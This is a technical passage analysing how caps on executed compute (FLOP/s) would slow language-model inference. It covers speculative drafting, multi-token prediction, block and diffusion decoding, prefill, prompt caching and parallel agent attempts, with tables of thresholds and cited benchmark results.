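| 8 | 4.3 | 108 | 2.3 times | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 16 | 4.9 | 83 | 3.9 times | 4.5 × 10¹³ |

Drafts longer than about five tokens make the stream slower, because the server rejects most of the later guesses and the small model still needs time to write them.

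With eight drafted tokens, the stream uses five times the arithmetic of an ordinary one, which is still under 2% of the H100's peak. A cap below 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would slow it, and at 1.5 × 10¹³ it would be no faster than an ordinary stream. The operator could then use shorter drafts. With two drafted tokens, the stream still reaches 95 tokens per second under a cap of 1.8 × 10¹³. Drafting therefore gives some speedup until the cap is close to 6.7 × 10¹², where ordinary decode also starts to slow. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is almost three million times the level at which the eight-token stream slows.

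The extra arithmetic from drafting matters more when many streams share a cap. Under a cap of a tenth of the H100's peak, the operator could run 30 ordinary streams at 48 tokens per second each, or about seven streams at 112 with five-token drafts. Smaller batches also speed up each stream, but they require more chips to run the same number of copies, while drafting reduces the number of copies that can run under the cap.

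### Where the gain runs out

Larger batches and a cap both reduce a chip's idle arithmetic capacity, so tests of drafting at increasing batch sizes give a rough idea of how well it would work under a tight cap.

Erdil's model of commercial service predicts large speedups at 80% acceptance. Llama 3.1 405B goes from 35 to 71 tokens per second per stream at a similar cost per token. For Llama 3 70B, he writes of a 66% increase, but his table of the best setups shows a rise from 69 to 95, or 38%, at nearly the same cost per token. The batches shrink as the streams speed up, from 80 streams to 26 for the larger model and from 127 to 73 for the smaller.

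*AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested drafting on a Qwen3-8B agent that writes code for programming-competition problems. One method used EAGLE-3, a small network that drafts tokens from the large model's internal state. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one stream, but slower when the server could batch more than 32 streams. The server rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's drafted tokens and 89% of those from a simpler method that copies phrases from earlier text.

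Wang and colleagues also timed the model's layers on an A100. The time for the fully connected layers began to grow in proportion to batch size beyond 256 streams. The crossover formula gives 161 streams, so the arithmetic limit came later than predicted in this direct measurement, as it had in He and colleagues' comparison of rated figures.

The batch size at which drafting stops helping varies between tests. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with the serving program vLLM, using EAGLE to answer grade-school maths questions. The speed-up fell from 1.73 times with one stream to 1.21 times with 128, so drafting still helped. *Margins, Not Windows* (2026) tested the same model on the same set of questions with the newer EAGLE-3, and the speed-up fell from 1.93 times to 1.14 times by a batch of 16. The agent's text may have been harder to guess than the maths answers. Differences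 in draft length or software more likely explain the gap between the two maths tests.

A shortage of arithmetic doesn't explain every loss of speed-up either. On ordinary conversations, Liu and colleagues found that going from 1 stream to 32 cut the speed-up from 1.96 to 1.72 times for Llama 3 70B on four H100s, and from 1.68 to 1.61 times for the 8B model on one. They attribute this to a shortage of arithmetic. But 32 streams, each with three drafted tokens plus one other, come to 128 tokens per pass, well below the 295 at which arithmetic is predicted to become the H100's limit.

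Some methods draft a tree of alternatives at each position instead of a single chain, which raises the chance that one of them is right. Liu and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-8B with one stream. A chain of three drafted tokens gave 2.25 tokens per pass and ran 1.65 times as fast as ordinary decode. A tree of 21 gave 2.92 tokens per pass and ran 1.85 times as fast. The large model processed 4 tokens per pass for the chain and 22 for the tree. Per output token, the chain therefore used about 1.8 times the arithmetic of ordinary decode, and the tree about 7.5 times. By a batch of 64, the tree was slower than ordinary decode on every task, while the chain was still faster.

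*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes one of the fastest forms of speculative decoding. While the large model checks one draft, the small model, running on its own chips, prepares continuations for the likely results of the check. Llama 3.1 70B ran almost five times as fast as with ordinary decoding, and 30% faster than with the best existing drafting methods. Unused continuations add arithmetic, but only in the small model. Under a cap on rated capacity, the extra chips would count in full.

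An operator can also switch drafting off when arithmetic runs short. *EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers at once and is then trained on them. Most answers finish early, and a few long ones then run almost alone. In one run, 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds and the last took about 123. The software uses roofline estimates to predict whether drafting would make generation at least 5% faster. It left drafting off for the first 6 to 11% of decoding steps, and the full system cut generation time by up to 24%. An operator under a cap could apply the same rule using the capped rate instead of the chip's own.

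Kim and colleagues used a copy of the large model, with most of its weights compressed to 4 bits, as the drafter. The server kept 95 to 98% of the drafted tokens, so little work was wasted on rejected ones. But the copy does as much arithmetic per token as the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two models together processed about 17.6 tokens for every 8.6 they produced, so the arithmetic doubled even though nearly all the guesses were right. To keep the total down, drafts must be accurate and also take little arithmetic to produce.

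Drafting helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because the drafted tokens need experts that the chip would not otherwise have read. Under Erdil's assumption of random routing, nine tokens from one stream of DeepSeek-R1 need about 4.8 times as many weights as one token but yield only 4.3 tokens, so the stream would run slower than without drafting. With two drafted tokens, it would run about 19% faster at best. *The economics of speculative decoding*, a blog post from August 2026, similarly finds that a server running DeepSeek-V4-Flash sometimes does better without drafts at small batches. Drafting also adds time to latent attention, since a second token per pass is enough to make arithmetic the limit for that step on a B200.

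Measured results are much better than these calculations suggest. In LMSYS's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s, drafting made a single stream about four times as fast. Both calculations leave out the time a large server takes to launch programs and exchange results between chips. This happens once per pass, however many tokens the pass contains, so drafting spreads the time over several tokens. Consecutive words of one text may also share more experts than random routing implies.

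### Writing several tokens per pass

Multi-token prediction builds the drafter into the model as extra output layers, which are trained with the rest of the model and propose the tokens after the next one. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.8 times on science questions for GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. The server kept the first drafted token 92% of the time, the second 68% and the third 38%. That works out to 2.8 to 3 tokens kept for every 4 processed, depending on whether each rate assumes the earlier drafted tokens were kept. The arithmetic per token was therefore 1.3 to 1.4 times that of ordinary decode. The increase was smaller in LMSYS's figures for R1, where the model kept an average of 1.85 of the two tokens processed in each pass, so arithmetic per token rose by only 8%.

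Block decoding goes further by letting the model fill in a group of tokens in any order. Gat, Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2025) retrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to do this in *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator*. In each pass, the model predicts all the tokens in the block that are still blank. The server uses the model's uncertainty about each prediction to decide which ones it can accept together without much risk of contradiction, and a threshold sets how much uncertainty it tolerates. In the next pass, the model uses the accepted tokens to fill in more.

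At the cautious setting, Qwen3-8B scored 37.2 on a test of programming problems with 3.9 times fewer passes than ordinary decoding, which scored 36.6. At the faster setting, it needed 5.4 times fewer passes, but its score fell to 33.3. The gain in speed is smaller than the reduction in passes if a pass over a whole block takes longer than an ordinary pass.

Every pass runs the full block through the model, including tokens it has already settled. Each finished block also has to go through once more so that the server can store its keys and values. For a block of b tokens and s times fewer passes, the arithmetic per token is therefore

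b / s + 1

times that of ordinary decode. Gat and colleagues trained on blocks of 2 to 16 tokens. A block of 16 with three times fewer passes would cost 6.3 times the ordinary arithmetic, and a block of 8 would cost 3.7 times.

Diffusion language models apply the same idea to much longer blocks, or to a whole answer. They start with every position blank and fill in the blanks over a series of passes. Gat and colleagues list three open diffusion models, DiffuCoder, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream-Coder, as needing one pass per token, the same as ordinary decode. A model that wrote a 256-token answer this way, without reusing earlier results, would do 256 times the arithmetic of ordinary decode. If it needed only 32 passes, it would make an eighth as many passes as ordinary decode but do 32 times the arithmetic per token.

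As long as reading the weights limits the speed, a diffusion model's arithmetic rate depends on block length, not the number of passes. A pass over 256 tokens does 256 times the arithmetic of a pass over one token in about the same time. On an H100 with 8-bit weights, this is 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 87% of the chip's peak. Of the decoding methods here, only this one could let a single stream use nearly all of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

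For each method, the next table gives the cap at which it starts to slow down and the lower cap at which it is no faster than ordinary decode. The lower cap is the method's arithmetic per token, relative to ordinary decode, times the 6.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s that an ordinary stream uses. Multiplying the lower cap by the method's speed-up gives the higher one. The speed-ups come from different models and tests, so the caps are order-of-magnitude estimates for a stream on one H100.

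| Method | Speed-up | Arithmetic per token | Cap that starts to slow it, FLOP/s | Cap that removes the gain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, three drafted tokens | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹² |
| Small model, eight drafted tokens | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Tree of 21 drafted tokens | 1.85 times | 7.5 times | 9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ |
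| Block of 16, three times fewer passes | up to 3 times | 6.3 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Diffusion, 256 tokens in 32 passes | up to 8 times | 32 times | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

A stream that runs five times as fast because it is spread over many chips would need caps five times as high. Even then, the highest figure in the table would be about 1/12,000 of Aguirre's cap. More accurate drafters waste less arithmetic, so they would lower these thresholds. Liu and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best drafting method at each position could raise the speed-up to 4.9 times.

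### Reading long inputs

Arithmetic limits prefill even for a single stream, because the chip applies each weight to thousands of input tokens at once. Erdil expects chips to reach at least 50% of their peak arithmetic rate during prefill, compared with about 17% in his example of efficient decode. LMSYS's test of R1 fits his estimate, with eight H100s processing 52,300 input tokens per second. That required about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for calculations with the weights, or 49% of the server's 16-bit peak.

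Suppose an agent running R1, with its 37 billion active parameters, opens files totalling 100,000 tokens. The arithmetic on the weights is

100,000 × 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Attention adds more arithmetic, because each token also has to be compared with every token before it. By Erdil's formula, one comparison takes 4 × (layers) × (heads) × (size of a head) FLOP. For R1, that is 4 × 61 × 128 × 128, or about 4 million. (R1 needs four times as many FLOP per comparison in decode, because it then works directly on the compressed cache. Servers unpack the cache for prefill, as *The economics of speculative decoding* explains.) The average token has 50,000 others before it, so the comparisons add up to 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the arithmetic on the weights, which brings the total to 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

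| Cap on executed FLOP/s | Time to read, weights only | Time to read, with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.07 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 7.4 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 10¹⁴ | 74 seconds | 4.6 minutes |
| 10¹³ | 12 minutes | 46 minutes |

No operator could reach the times in the top row, because that would take 100,000 H100s working perfectly together on one document. An eight-H100 server running at half its 16-bit peak would need about 7 seconds to process a new set of files, so a cap would start to slow this agent below about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the agent would wait almost five minutes for each new set of files, although it could still write at full speed. A cap of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 14 times the one that slows an ordinary stream on a single H100.

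Newer designs bring the total closer to the weights-only column. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two kinds of attention. One compresses the earlier text 128-fold along its length. The other compresses the earlier text lightly, scores the resulting positions, and attends only to the 512 or so that score highest.

H20s would let an operator escape most of a rated cap during decode, but they don't speed up reading, because prefill needs the rated arithmetic. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an agent would take about 3.5 seconds to read the 100,000 tokens, and replacing the H100s with 106 H20s would not shorten that.

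### Prompt caching

Epoch AI estimates that agents read about 25 tokens for each one they write, compared with 3.6 in DeepSeek's chat service. Suppose an agent's request has 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Writing the output at 50 tokens per second takes 20 seconds. Reading the input with R1 takes 3.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so under a cap of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it would take about another 20 seconds, halving the agent's speed. If the agent wrote 500 tokens per second, a cap of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to halve its speed.

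Most of that input is usually text the model has already processed, because at each step an agent calls a tool, adds the result to its history and sends the whole history back to the model. With prompt caching, the server keeps the keys and values from the previous step and computes them only for the new text. If the history changes near the start, the server has to recompute everything after the change.

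An agent that takes 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each ends with a history of 100,000 tokens. Without caching, the model reads 2.55 million tokens in total, which takes about 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for R1. With caching, it reads 100,000, which takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, including unpacking the compressed cache at each step. Under a cap of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the reading would take about an hour and a half without caching and a little over five minutes with it.

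Caching cuts the number of tokens processed 25-fold, but it cuts arithmetic by less, because each new token still has to attend to the whole history. The server also has to store the cache between steps.

If 23,000 of the 25,000 input tokens are in the cache, reading the other 2,000 takes less arithmetic than writing the 1,000-token answer. The cap that would halve the agent's speed then falls from 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A cap therefore slows an agent that keeps opening new files much more than one that keeps working on the same text.

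### Several attempts at once

An agent can also save time by trying several solutions in parallel and keeping the first one that passes a test. The server runs these attempts as a batch of separate streams, so a cap limits them in the same way as copies serving different customers. The server has to process their shared opening text only once, but it then generates separate tokens for each attempt.

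Running 64 attempts in parallel with R1 on short texts, at 50 tokens per second each, takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, an agent that makes one attempt at a time needs ten rounds on average, while an agent that makes 64 at once almost always succeeds in the first round. A cap of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s allows 27 parallel attempts, and at least one succeeds in the first round 94% of the time. A cap of 10¹³ allows only two, so the agent needs about five rounds on average. At 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s the gain disappears, because the cap allows only one stream at this speed.

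Parallel work takes much more arithmetic when histories are long. With 100,000 tokens of context, attention raises each R1 stream at 50 tokens per second to about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 64 attempts take 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Helpers that read different files take even more, because they share no cache. If an agent has 100 of them read 100,000 tokens each, the reading takes 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 27 seconds under a cap of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 45 minutes under a cap of 10¹⁵.
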